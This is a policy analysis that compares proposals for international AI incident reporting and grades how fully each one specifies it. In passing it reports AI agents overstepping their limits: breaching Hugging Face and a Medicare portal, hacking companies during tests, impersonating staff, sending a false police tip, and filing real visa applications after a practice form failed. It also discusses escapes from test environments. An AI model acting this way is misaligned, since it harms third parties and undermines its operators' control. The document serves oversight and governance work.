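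Six people proposed the Global AI Observatory: Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, Joshua Tan of the Metagovernance Project, Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, and the professors Geoff Mulgan of University College London and Thomas Malone of MIT. Like the designers of the Commission on Frontier AI, they modelled it on the IPCC, but they wanted it to work much faster and gather its own facts. Governments, scientific bodies and universities would be members. Scientists would do most of the work, and governments would decide how to respond.

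### Six activities, or four

| Activity | What Mulgan and colleagues propose | What developers would probably have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Standardized reports on "critical interactions between AI systems and the real world" | An account of the event, and metadata on training and evaluation |
| Registry of crucial AI systems | A list of the applications with the largest social and economic effects, and ideally rules on access to models | Numbers of users, hours of use, and access for outside researchers |
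| Shared data | Figures on spending, geography, key fields and uses | Investment figures |
| Working groups | Studies of AI's effects on jobs, education, media and health care | Data on how people use their products |
| Policy options | Model laws that countries can adapt | Nothing |
| Annual report | Patterns, choices for governments, and forecasts of technologies due within two or three years | Some notice of coming products, if the forecasts are to be any good |

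The right-hand column is mostly inference. Mulgan and colleagues list training and evaluation metadata among the contents of an incident report and want rules on access to models, but they never write that developers must provide anything.

The registry would rank applications by the number of people affected, the hours people spend with them and the stakes. Only the companies have good figures for the first two. Other proposals would instead register training runs, which would record large models before anyone uses them. A chatbot with 100 million users would be near the top of the GAIO's list. An unreleased model would probably not be on it, though OpenAI says such a model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

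Mulgan and colleagues point to a registry in Singapore as a precedent. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) names others in the European Union, Amsterdam, Helsinki and Chile, all of which catalogue public-sector AI systems. A government can fill such a catalogue by listing its own systems, but a global registry of commercial products would need the companies' help.

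The proposal appeared in three versions. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, an American nonprofit, published the one summarized above on 6 July 2023. Mulgan and Siddarth kept all six activities in an essay for the magazine *Noema*. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, which Mulgan, Malone and colleagues wrote for MIT's business school, has only four. It leaves out the shared data, the policy options and the rules on access to models, so it would require even less of developers. The incident database comes first in all three versions.

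All three versions use the same main example, the danger that AI could help someone create a pathogen. The *Noema* version adds a second, Rotterdam's troubled use of an algorithm to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. A database that covered both would be far broader than one for frontier AI, because Rotterdam's algorithm was tiny compared with a large language model and any threshold based on computing power would have excluded it.

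### Who would file a report, and who would read it

| Question | What the proposal's authors write | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who files? | Employees could report harmful or illegal actions, with incentives | Whether developers, governments or victims would file too |
| Is filing compulsory? | Nothing | Presumably it is voluntary, since the GAIO would have no powers |
| Do near misses count? | The *Noema* essay mentions a database of "incidents and risks" | Whether a "risk" includes an escape that harmed nobody |
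| What does a report contain? | The system's purpose, its uses, the consequences, and metadata on training and evaluation | Date, severity, cause and the developer's response |
| Who checks it? | Scientists do the GAIO's main work | Whether anyone verifies a report before it enters the database |
| Who may read it? | Reports could help countries to coordinate | Whether the public sees everything, or anything |

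The proposal sets no deadline and describes no follow-up. Standardized reports are meant to support coordination across borders and lower the risk of miscommunication in an AI arms race, but that aim is too general to draft a procedure from. The list of contents is the only usable detail, so the grade is "named only".

That list would be hard to complete, however. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the independent AI Incident Database, lists the metadata stored with each report: title, source, author, submitter, publication date, incident date and incident number. Most of these fields describe the report itself, so anyone with a newspaper article can fill them in. The GAIO's fields instead describe the AI system, and for a commercial model only the developer could complete the part about training and evaluation. Kolt and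 colleagues would keep training methods out of incident reports so that companies would be less afraid to file them. Mulgan and colleagues ask for some of this information without offering confidentiality. Their main example would also need confidentiality, because a detailed public entry about a pathogen could help someone else make one.

Whistleblowing is the proposal's best way to learn about incidents that companies don't report, but the idea needs more work. Mulgan and colleagues have in mind the US government's "generous incentives" for employees who report wrongdoing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, pays informants a share of the penalties it collects because of their tips. An observatory that could not impose fines would need another way to fund rewards, and it would have to protect informants from employers in countries where it had no legal standing. Rewards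 for exposing "harmful or illegal actions" also suit misconduct better than honest accidents.

### The Carnegie Council's framework

Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) came out a day before the GAIO article. The council wrote it with IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards, after expert workshops in Paris and Geneva that Mulgan also attended. It has five components:

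- a neutral technical organization that keeps track of which laws, practices and standards have won the widest acceptance
- a Global AI Observatory
- a body with limited enforcement powers that promotes compliance with global standards
- a toolbox for assessing and certifying AI systems, which their developers would not be allowed to use on themselves
- free technical tools for audits and transparency

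This observatory would handle standardized reports on the characteristics, functions and features of AI systems that companies have released. The council does not specify who would write them. It wants updates as close to real time as possible, so that governments can respond before a system does significant harm. It also expects the reports to show whether systems comply with agreed standards.

The observatory would record incidents in one of four separate registries. The others would list new and expected applications, record each system's history (including tests, updates and the experience of states that had deployed it), and trace the provenance of data, code and models. The history registry might be more useful for incident monitoring than the council suggests. A health ministry considering buying a diagnostic system could look up what had gone wrong in other countries' hospitals, including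 faults that staff had caught in time. Governments would probably find it easier to share their experience as customers than companies would to report on themselves.

The council calls its plan a skeleton and admits it leaves "countless questions" about how the mechanisms would work and how they could earn trust.

### Starting without a treaty

Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, explain how the observatory could begin through soft law, meaning norms, codes and standards that are not legally binding. Soft law can still influence behaviour, and it sometimes leads to binding law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, started without legal force. Wallach and his colleagues think that only one of the framework's five components, the body with enforcement powers, requires a treaty. The GAIO would benefit from a treaty,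 or at least a formal resolution, but could start with neither.

They also propose a more extensive incident registry than earlier texts did. A footnote compares it to the AI Incident Database, except that it would also include incidents that had not been publicly reported and incidents outside industry. The observatory would publish interim reports on notable incidents between its annual reports, which gives it a definite use for what it learns. Together with the list of contents from Mulgan and colleagues, this would be just enough to rate the observatory "partly specified".

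For incidents that nobody has made public, Wallach and colleagues suggest voluntary self-reporting and confidential channels for whistleblowers. In another footnote, they grant that it is difficult to build enough trust for people to share such information. They call this problem central to their wider project but set it aside as "not germane to this paper". They also defer the structure of the GAIO and the roadmap for creating it.

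### Easy to found, hard to fill

A body like this can be cheap to run. The IPCC's proposed budget for 2022 was about $6 million, and its authority comes from a scientific process, not a treaty. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) compared the IPCC with the IAEA, ICAO and CERN and judged it the most promising model for a first step. They noted that new ICAO standards take two years on average and that a global AI treaty looked extraordinarily difficult. But they also warned that governments could dismiss the recommendations of an IPCC for AI, and that developers rarely disclose much about their models' data, computing power or deployment, which would significantly hinder its research.

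Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes binding coordination on many aspects of AI as "close to impossible" under present conditions, which is a reason to prefer the Global AI Observatory to a treaty. The report also finds that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI's capabilities and failures, so the observatory's database would probably contain little.

An observatory would depend on AI companies for access to their logs. The comparison with climate science obscures this difficulty, because climate scientists can measure sea temperatures without the help of oil companies. An observatory could use published studies instead, but Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that an emphasis on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information that developers hold.

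Mulgan and colleagues argue that attempts to control the agenda without pooling knowledge are unlikely to survive for long. This gives companies a long-term reason to volunteer their failures, but their lawyers have more immediate worries. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that companies and governments would contribute to a shared system. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) reports that after eight years this has not happened in the way he hoped. An honest account of how a product hurt someone would help a plaintiff's lawyer. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the result. Many companies do collect complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in their models, but they avoid describing them as harms.

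Governments also hesitate to collect evidence of harm. McGregor thinks this is politically hard because it could increase the liabilities of powerful firms. Security data is easier to collect, since governments have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades and most people accept that this serves everyone. He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and to label them as such.

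McGregor's experience is about the closest anyone has come to testing the GAIO's voluntary approach. The test is imperfect because a small nonprofit has less standing than a body with governments among its members, whose requests companies might answer. But official backing would not remove the fear of lawsuits, and could increase it if courts gave more weight to an official record. The GAIO design also starts in a harder place than McGregor recommends. The Rotterdam case concerned harm to citizens, whereas a database of break-ins and escapes by AI agents would fit the security tradition and be more relevant to frontier AI.

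The observatory could get reports without having any powers of its own. Insurers, for example, could refuse to cover developers that do not file them. Wallach and colleagues count insurance requirements as soft law, although they do not apply the idea to incidents. Legal requirements would be stronger. The EU and California now compel companies to report some incidents, and other countries may follow. A GAIO founded in 2023 could not have relied on these laws. In November 2026, according to an entry in the OECD's *AIM*, a monitor of AI incidents in the news, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that would mandate rapid incident reporting, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June.

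If member states agreed to forward copies of such reports, the observatory could learn some of what companies would rather not disclose while remaining inexpensive and powerless. However, the reports would cover only events above each country's legal threshold, and governments would withhold some of them. Even so, McGregor notes that the infrastructure for collecting, analysing and distributing this information at scale does not yet exist, and an observatory would be well suited to building it.

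### What exists instead

Nobody appears to have founded the GAIO, but the United Nations has since taken on something like its proposed annual report. The General Assembly adopted a resolution in August 2025 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and member states launched it the following month, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). The panel's mandate is to synthesize existing research in annual reports on AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. That mandate does not call for collecting incident reports.

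Two databases do part of the GAIO's first task. The larger is the OECD's monitor, which listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost fully automated process:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
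3. Another model writes a summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, using three of the articles.
4. The system adds further articles for up to four days.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles. When the cause of an incident emerges slowly, the short window makes later articles likely to end up under a separate event. The total also includes much that an incident investigator would not need. In November, for example, Norway's restrictions on new data centres counted as a hazard because of the possible effect on electricity supplies. The OECD has been developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, using its common reporting framework.

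The AI Incident Database is smaller and relies more on human editors. It held 657 incidents in May 2024, and the highest incident number on its home page in mid-November 2026 was 1828. Atherton (2026) counted 148 new incident numbers between May and July, some for older events that editors had only just reached. Anyone may report an incident or near harm. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares the database with AIAAIC, a similar collection of incidents and controversies. Both review submissions before publishing them, and neither offers an incentive to report. They record different data fields, which makes them harder to combine. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts incidents because it depends on public media reports.

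Incident 1828 took place in late October, when AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and impersonated staff. Trajectory told Epoch that the agents were publicly available frontier models. Epoch published an account but named neither the models nor their developers, because it had not verified which ones were involved. That account would have left the GAIO's fields for training and evaluation blank until Trajectory or a developer chose to fill them in.

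## Proposals that start from incidents and emergencies

The Global AI Observatory would improve governments' understanding of AI over several years. Other proposals aim to ensure that somebody hears about an emergency in time to contain it. Although emergencies are their main concern, most of these proposals describe their reporting rules in little detail.

### The Geotechnology Stability Board

Political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in *The AI Power Paradox*, an August 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. The board would try to prevent AI crises, respond to those that happened and stop them from spreading between countries. National regulators and standards bodies would support it. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman consider as important to geopolitical stability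 as the biggest banks are to financial stability.

The proposed board is based on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the banking crisis. Its members, mainly finance ministries, central banks and regulators, look for weaknesses in the financial system and agree on remedies, which each country then carries out under its own laws. Unlike the Financial Stability Board, the new board could take down an extremely dangerous model that someone had put online, or direct national authorities to do so.

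Taking down a model works only until others have copied it, so the board would need to hear about the model within hours. Bremmer and Suleyman want a direct line between the board and the companies for enforcement and crisis management, but do not require companies to use it when something goes wrong. The board's incident function is therefore graded "absent", even though responding to crises is one of the board's main jobs.

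The financial system offers more useful examples than the essay draws on. Since 2013, supervisors have pooled data on the largest banks' debts to one another, so they can see which banks would be hit next if one failed. The AI counterpart would be a list of the hospitals, banks and power companies that depend on each major model. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board also published a common format for reporting cyberattacks and other operational failures, because a bank that operates in several countries may have to report the same event to several regulators.

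### The Venice statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists from China and the West. In September 2024 the participants met in Venice and called for emergency-preparedness agreements between states. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, were among the signatories. Their plan starts with national authorities:

1. Each state sets up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within its borders.
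2. The authorities together write a global contingency plan for severe incidents.
3. An international body brings the authorities together and ensures that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including the registration of models, disclosure, and "tripwires", which are warning signs agreed in advance.
4. Over time, the body could set standards for verification, and states could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

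The body would get most of its information from the national authorities. Those authorities and outside experts would set up incident reporting, but the statement doesn't specify which events count, what a report contains or when it is due, so the grade is "named only".

The contingency plan is the statement's most useful idea, because a warning is of little use if nobody has decided who will act on it. Suppose an American company's agent, running in a data centre in Singapore, attacks a hospital network in Germany. The German authorities would want to know whom to call and whether that person could order the data centre to switch the agent off. The authorities could settle both questions beforehand without agreeing on how dangerous future models will be.

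### What the United Nations kept

In December 2023 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that included Bremmer, published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It listed seven functions for international institutions, the sixth of which was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses. The experts wanted a global capacity to react quickly to threats to international stability, and they did not rule out that an AI system could escape control.

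They did not write rules for this function, so it too counts as "named only". But they pointed to two systems that could inspire the reporting: the IAEA's arrangements for nuclear safety and security, and the World Health Organization's disease surveillance. The second has a feature that the IAEA's notification convention lacks, a simple test for deciding which events to report. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a country that detects a worrying outbreak asks four questions:

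- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

The country has 48 hours to assess the event. If at least two answers are yes, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The WHO can also act on reports from other sources, such as the news media, and ask the country to verify them. The country then has 24 hours to send a first reply or acknowledge the request.

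Both rules would transfer well to AI. Under the four questions, an outbreak can be reportable before anyone has died, and a similar test could cover an agent that has escaped and could spread but has done no damage yet. The right to ask for verification would help a victim that, like Hugging Face at the time, cannot identify its attacker. An AI body could send the victim's account to every government with a frontier developer and expect answers the next day. But countries do not always follow the health regulations, and the WHO cannot punish them when they don't.

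The Advisory Body's final report, in September 2024, kept much less. Its seven recommendations included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small AI office within the UN secretariat, but no emergency body. Incident reporting remained as one purpose of the dialogue, where participants would voluntarily share significant incidents that had stretched or exceeded state agencies' capacity to respond.

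This function is graded "partly specified", higher than the interim version, because it suggests who would report (in practice, governments) and gives a usable trigger. But it would probably be less valuable. The dialogue was to meet twice a year, so a government could wait months to hear about a fault, and near misses would rarely strain a state agency. The report left room for a stronger institution, with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

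The General Assembly created a dialogue in August 2025, in the same resolution that created the scientific panel. The themes listed in the resolution range from gaps in countries' capacity to open-source software, but do not include sharing incidents.

### Two sets of recommendations from 2026

By 2026 there were many more real incidents to learn from, and two think tanks published recommendations on how to handle them. The first was The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, from February 2026. It presents ideas that had notable support, but not consensus, at a closed meeting in London in December 2025. The meeting was part of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the law. Its 36 participants came from 12 countries and included people from the OECD, UNESCO, AI safety institutes and frontier AI companies.

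The second, Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, came from GovAI, an AI governance research organization, in September 2026. It responds to that summer's breaches, including the one at Hugging Face.

| Point | Athens report | GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mandatory reports for severe incidents, voluntary ones for near misses | Mandatory reports for both, including events during training, evaluation and internal use |
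| Contents | Specific root causes, and corrective actions to prevent a repeat | A plan to fix the failure, backed by data that developers must preserve |
| Deadline | "Immediate" for severe incidents | Early reporting, encouraged by legal protection |
| Investigation | Companies review their own incidents | Independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses |
| Addressed to | Governments, regulators, companies and international bodies | Lawmakers in American states and the European Union |

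The Athens report and GovAI disagree about whether companies should have to report near misses. People at the London meeting worried that a purely mandatory system would produce poor reports, written only to satisfy the rules, and that companies would underreport serious harm to a purely voluntary one, for legal and reputational reasons. The Athens report tries to avoid both problems by making reports compulsory only for severe incidents. GovAI would require reports of near misses too, and would test "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.

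GovAI has the better case for frontier AI. Only a few companies would have to report, which limits the paperwork, and their voluntary disclosures in 2026 were often slow. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

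A duty to report near misses would still depend on someone recognizing them. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach but did not understand them. GovAI's less prominent recommendations, on preserving data and attributing agents more reliably, may therefore matter as much as the wider reporting duty. Good logs let an investigator reconstruct an event that the company misunderstood at the time, and reliable attribution lets a victim find out whose agent is in its systems.

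Reporting deadlines have a similar limitation, because they usually run from the moment a company discovers the event, and discovery can take longer than reporting. New York and Illinois will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours from the beginning of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Even a report on the day of discovery would have come about two months after the tip.

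The Athens report and GovAI differ most on investigation. The Athens report calls for independent audits and regular outside "health checks" of high-risk systems, but leaves the review of an incident to the company involved. GovAI objects that the investigations of the summer's breaches were voluntary and too limited to answer important questions. It also points out that the EU does not require an outside investigation or make developers share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Civil aviation does not let an airline decide how thoroughly its own crash is investigated, and there seems little reason to treat AI companies more leniently.

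The Athens report is stronger on how to respond once an incident has been detected. Many organizations have response plans they have never tested, and the participants wanted regular drills like those in aviation and nuclear power. The report recommends emergency powers for governments, with explicit conditions for using them. It also suggests "circuit breakers" that would automatically halt an AI system once it crossed a set risk threshold, much as stock exchanges stop trading during extreme price swings.

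### Who would receive the reports

GovAI's seven recommendations all concern national or EU rules. One would ensure that developers share lessons across the industry, which could spread those lessons to other countries, but it involves no international body. An international scheme with the same features would probably be graded "specified".

The Athens report divides its advice. It asks national authorities to define incidents, make companies report them, investigate trends and enforce the rules. For international institutions, it recommends:

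- shared repositories of incidents, to reveal patterns across countries
- secure channels for incidents that affect more than one jurisdiction
- guidance on using the OECD's common reporting framework
- money to help countries build their own systems

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the AI safety institutes, would help develop compatible reporting standards and common protocols for sharing information. The international part counts as "partly specified" because it gives a trigger for cross-border messages and relies on the OECD's framework for their contents, but it leaves open which institution would run the channels. Some participants doubted that common global standards were achievable, because countries differ in the risks they tolerate and in what their agencies can do. The report therefore recommends systems that can exchange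 information without requiring identical laws.

It also warns that safety institutes could lose their voluntary access to unreleased models if they had enforcement powers, and recommends that they advise regulators instead. Separate intermediaries, modelled on the centres through which companies already share cybersecurity warnings, would receive sensitive reports and pass them on without names. An international channel could use the same arrangement, but this would hide which developer's customers were at risk.

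Most other recent plans also send reports to national agencies. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and calls for a legally mandated regime focused on national security. The regime covers incidents after deployment, so it might not cover a model's escape during an internal test.

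In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance that does cover such escapes. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The event counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Companies can share reports of both with the three agencies.

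One of Hoefer's examples shows how broad this definition is. Anthropic asked a model to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Most rules that define an incident by the harm done would not cover the episode, but another government with an online visa form might want to know about it.

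### The American offer to China

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he presented the idea as a communication channel rather than a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, although China has long wanted to reopen that issue.

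China agreed within a week. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese State Council's version referred to "AI incidents". The two governments also set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and the next exchange is due in November.

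Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Bessent gave some idea of his concerns on *The Axios Show*, where he said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He also said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped persuade Beijing that the technology was powerful.

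In November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. But the public statements still did not explain who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel is "named only" because Bessent's description specifies who reports, but the other details are vague or missing.

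Such vagueness is risky in a channel meant to prevent misunderstandings. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union, which faced the same problem, opened their hotline in 1963 and signed an agreement in 1971 on what to tell each other. It required immediate notice of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each side also had to announce some missile launches in advance, and to warn the other if its early-warning systems picked up unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk.

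An AI agreement could copy the structure closely. Each government would report a loss of control over a model that could reach the other's networks, any attack by AI agents that it could not explain, and planned tests that might look hostile from outside. Reports of unexplained attacks would be the most valuable, because a victim could make one before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

The US government could pass on only what it knew, which depends on what companies tell it. Hoefer reports that in October a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. Until that process works, the government could learn about a breach in China from an official message sooner than it learns about one in California.

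Politics may also keep the channel narrow. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a disagreement about the dialogue's purpose. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on both countries' AI development. The analyst Paul Triolo does not expect arms control but thinks the talks could produce a "crisis management mechanism". The American government leans towards the more limited goal. Stan quotes a statement by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

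Keeping the channel separate from any limits on AI probably made it easier to agree on. But the channel connects only the United States and China. Australia, whose Medicare statistics portal an OpenAI agent breached in June, would have learned nothing from it.

### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed something broader on 28 October 2026, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway. In his voluntary pilot, governments, businesses and other users of AI would report serious failures across borders, including those that caused no harm. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) lays out how it would start:

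1. Participants agree on categories of incident and on the details to record.
2. They explore secure ways to collect and exchange reports.
3. They test the process and look for practical problems.
4. They decide whether a broader arrangement could work.

| Question | US–China channel | Singapore's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Either government | Governments, businesses and other users |
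| What triggers a report? | A serious incident, without a public definition | A serious failure, including near misses and events that no law requires anyone to report |
| What does it contain? | Not public | For participants to agree |
| By when? | Promptly | No deadline |
| What follows? | Not public | A review of the trial itself, with no procedure for individual incidents |
| Who can join? | Two countries | Any interested country |

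The pilot barely qualifies as "partly specified", because it has enough detail for someone to draft rules on who reports and on including near misses. Its main attraction is that reporting does not depend on developers. Wong argued that much of the current information on frontier AI safety comes from the companies that build the models, and that users see failures the companies may miss. A hospital does not need to know how a diagnostic agent was trained to report that it deleted records. Finding the cause would still require the developer's cooperation, which the plan includes no way to obtain.

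A voluntary scheme may also fail to attract contributions from companies, as the AI Incident Database has for years despite its founder's hopes. Singapore has a somewhat better chance of getting reports, since governments could begin with failures in their own offices. They hold at least some of those records and don't need a company's permission to describe what went wrong. Wong accepts that any exchange must respect security and commercial secrets, so the early reports may be fairly bland.

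It is also unclear who would receive the reports. Wong's pilot names no host, although in September he had endorsed a call for governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and for UN members to consider an international institution. Finland and Norway said that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but they set no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. If the experts do take it up, they could begin with the OECD's seven mandatory criteria and the reporting principles that Sidhu and colleagues published in July, which would save much of the work in the first step.

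## The proposals side by side

None of the international designs covered so far sets a deadline, in hours or days, for reporting an AI incident. Many also leave more basic matters unspecified.

The table below compares 17 designs. It omits national schemes and plans mentioned only briefly, such as MAGIC. Three rows cover separate proposals for an International AI Agency (IAIA), by Chesterman (2021), Belfield (2024), and Chesterman and Hall (2026). A dash means the designers give no answer. A question mark means the wording suggests an answer but is too vague to draft a rule from, and cells with a question mark do not count towards the grade.

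| Design | Names the task? | Who reports? | Trigger | Contents | Deadline and follow-up | Use of the information | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (2023) | No | – | – | – | – | – | Absent |
| Governance Organization (2023) | No | – | – | – | – | – | Absent |
| IAIO (2023) | No (?) | – | – | – | – | Sharing with regulators (?) | Absent |
| Geotechnology Stability Board (2023) | No | Companies (?) | – | – | – | Taking down models (?) | Absent |
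| IAIA (2024) | No | – | – | – | – | – | Absent |
| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | No (?) | National agency (?) | Accidental research discovery (?) | – | Containment (?) | – | Absent |
| GAIO (2023) | Yes | Employees (?) | "Incidents and risks" (?) | Purpose, uses, consequences, training and evaluation metadata | – | Coordination between countries (?) | Named only |
| UN interim report (2023) | Yes | – | – | – | – | Emergency response (?) | Named only |
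| Venice statement (2024) | Yes | National authorities (?) | – | – | – | Contingency plan (?) | Named only |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Named only |
| IAIA (2026) | Yes (?) | – | – | – | – | Sharing in a forum (?) | Named only |
| US–China channel (2026) | Yes | Either government | Serious incident (?) | – | Promptly (?) | – | Named only |
| IAIA (2021) | Yes | States | Emergency that threatens harm abroad | – | – | Joint response (?) | Partly specified |
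| GAIO, expanded version | Yes | Volunteers and whistleblowers (?) | Incidents not yet public (?) | As in the 2023 version | – | Interim reports on notable incidents | Partly specified |
| UN final report (2024) | Yes | Governments, by implication | Incident that strains state agencies | – | – | Discussion at meetings (?) | Partly specified |
| Athens report (2026) | Yes | National authorities (?) | Incident affecting several countries | OECD framework | – | Finding patterns (?) | Partly specified |
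| Singapore's pilot (2026) | Yes | Governments, businesses, other users | Serious failure, including near misses | To be agreed | – | – | Partly specified |

Six designs are graded "absent", six "named only", five "partly specified" and none "specified". Including the two other institutions that Ho and colleagues sketched would bring the "absent" group to eight. Each "partly specified" design has the minimum for that grade, which is two firm answers beyond naming the task.

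If every doubtful cell were counted in the designers' favour, seven designs would move up, and the Athens report and both versions of the GAIO would reach "specified". The 2026 IAIA would help to write standards for incident reporting, and it would drop to "absent" if that does not count as collecting incidents. No reading of these texts gives a deadline more precise than "promptly".

These 17 proposals are a selection; Maas and Villalobos had already found 49 by 2023. Some were included because they are prominent and others because they deal with incidents, so a random sample would probably contain a larger share of "absent" grades.

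### What developers would disclose

A design can receive a low grade and still require developers to hand over a lot of information. The next table shows when they would have to do so under four designs that supervise development and under the GAIO, which does not supervise it. Question marks again indicate doubt.

| Design | Before training | During training | At release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
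| Governance Organization | Registration of the training run (?) | Evidence for inspectors (?) | – | – |
| IAIO, through national regulators | Model card, training data, hardware, risk assessment | Evidence that training used the declared hardware (?) | How the company follows guidance on sharing models | – |
| IAIA (2024), with its national rules | Notice of the run, and later a safety case | Security measures, data-centre usage | Results of safety tests | – |
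| MIRI draft agreement | Training code, supervised access to data, estimated operations | Changes to the procedure, intermediate versions | – | – |
| GAIO | – | – | Numbers of users, hours of use (?) | Purpose, uses, consequences, metadata, with no duty to file |

The column for what happens after an incident is the emptiest. It has one entry, and that one is voluntary.

The contrast is sharpest in Belfield's plan because he describes national rules for each stage of a model's life. Before a large training run, a company might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear power plants need. It would include the expected capabilities and risks, security arrangements and testing plans. Regulators might eventually have to approve the run, as they do rocket launches.

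During training, auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymized reports on how customers used the chips. They could also send cryptographic challenges to random chips, since a chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The company would tell the government how it protected the model's weights from theft. Before release, it would share its safety test results, and a regulator could refuse permission to deploy the model.

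These rules would produce extensive records on every frontier model. But the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, and a company required to share only its test results could report how well the agents hacked without mentioning that they had left the test environment.

### The Hugging Face breach under each design

The table shows what each institution would have learned through its own channels if it had existed in July 2026, with the United States as a member and national laws as they were. Anyone could have read Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July and OpenAI's on 21 July.

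| Design | Who would have told it, and when? | With what content? | Clause that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Nobody | None | A right to request companies' records |
| Governance Organization | Nobody | None | A standard requiring states to collect and forward reports |
| IAIO | Nobody | None | Incident reporting as a condition of certification |
| Geotechnology Stability Board | OpenAI, if it chose to, from 20 July | Not settled | A duty to use the direct line |
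| IAIA (2024) | Nobody | None | A duty to report what models do during tests |
| MIRI draft agreement | Nobody | None | A duty to report loss of control over permitted models |
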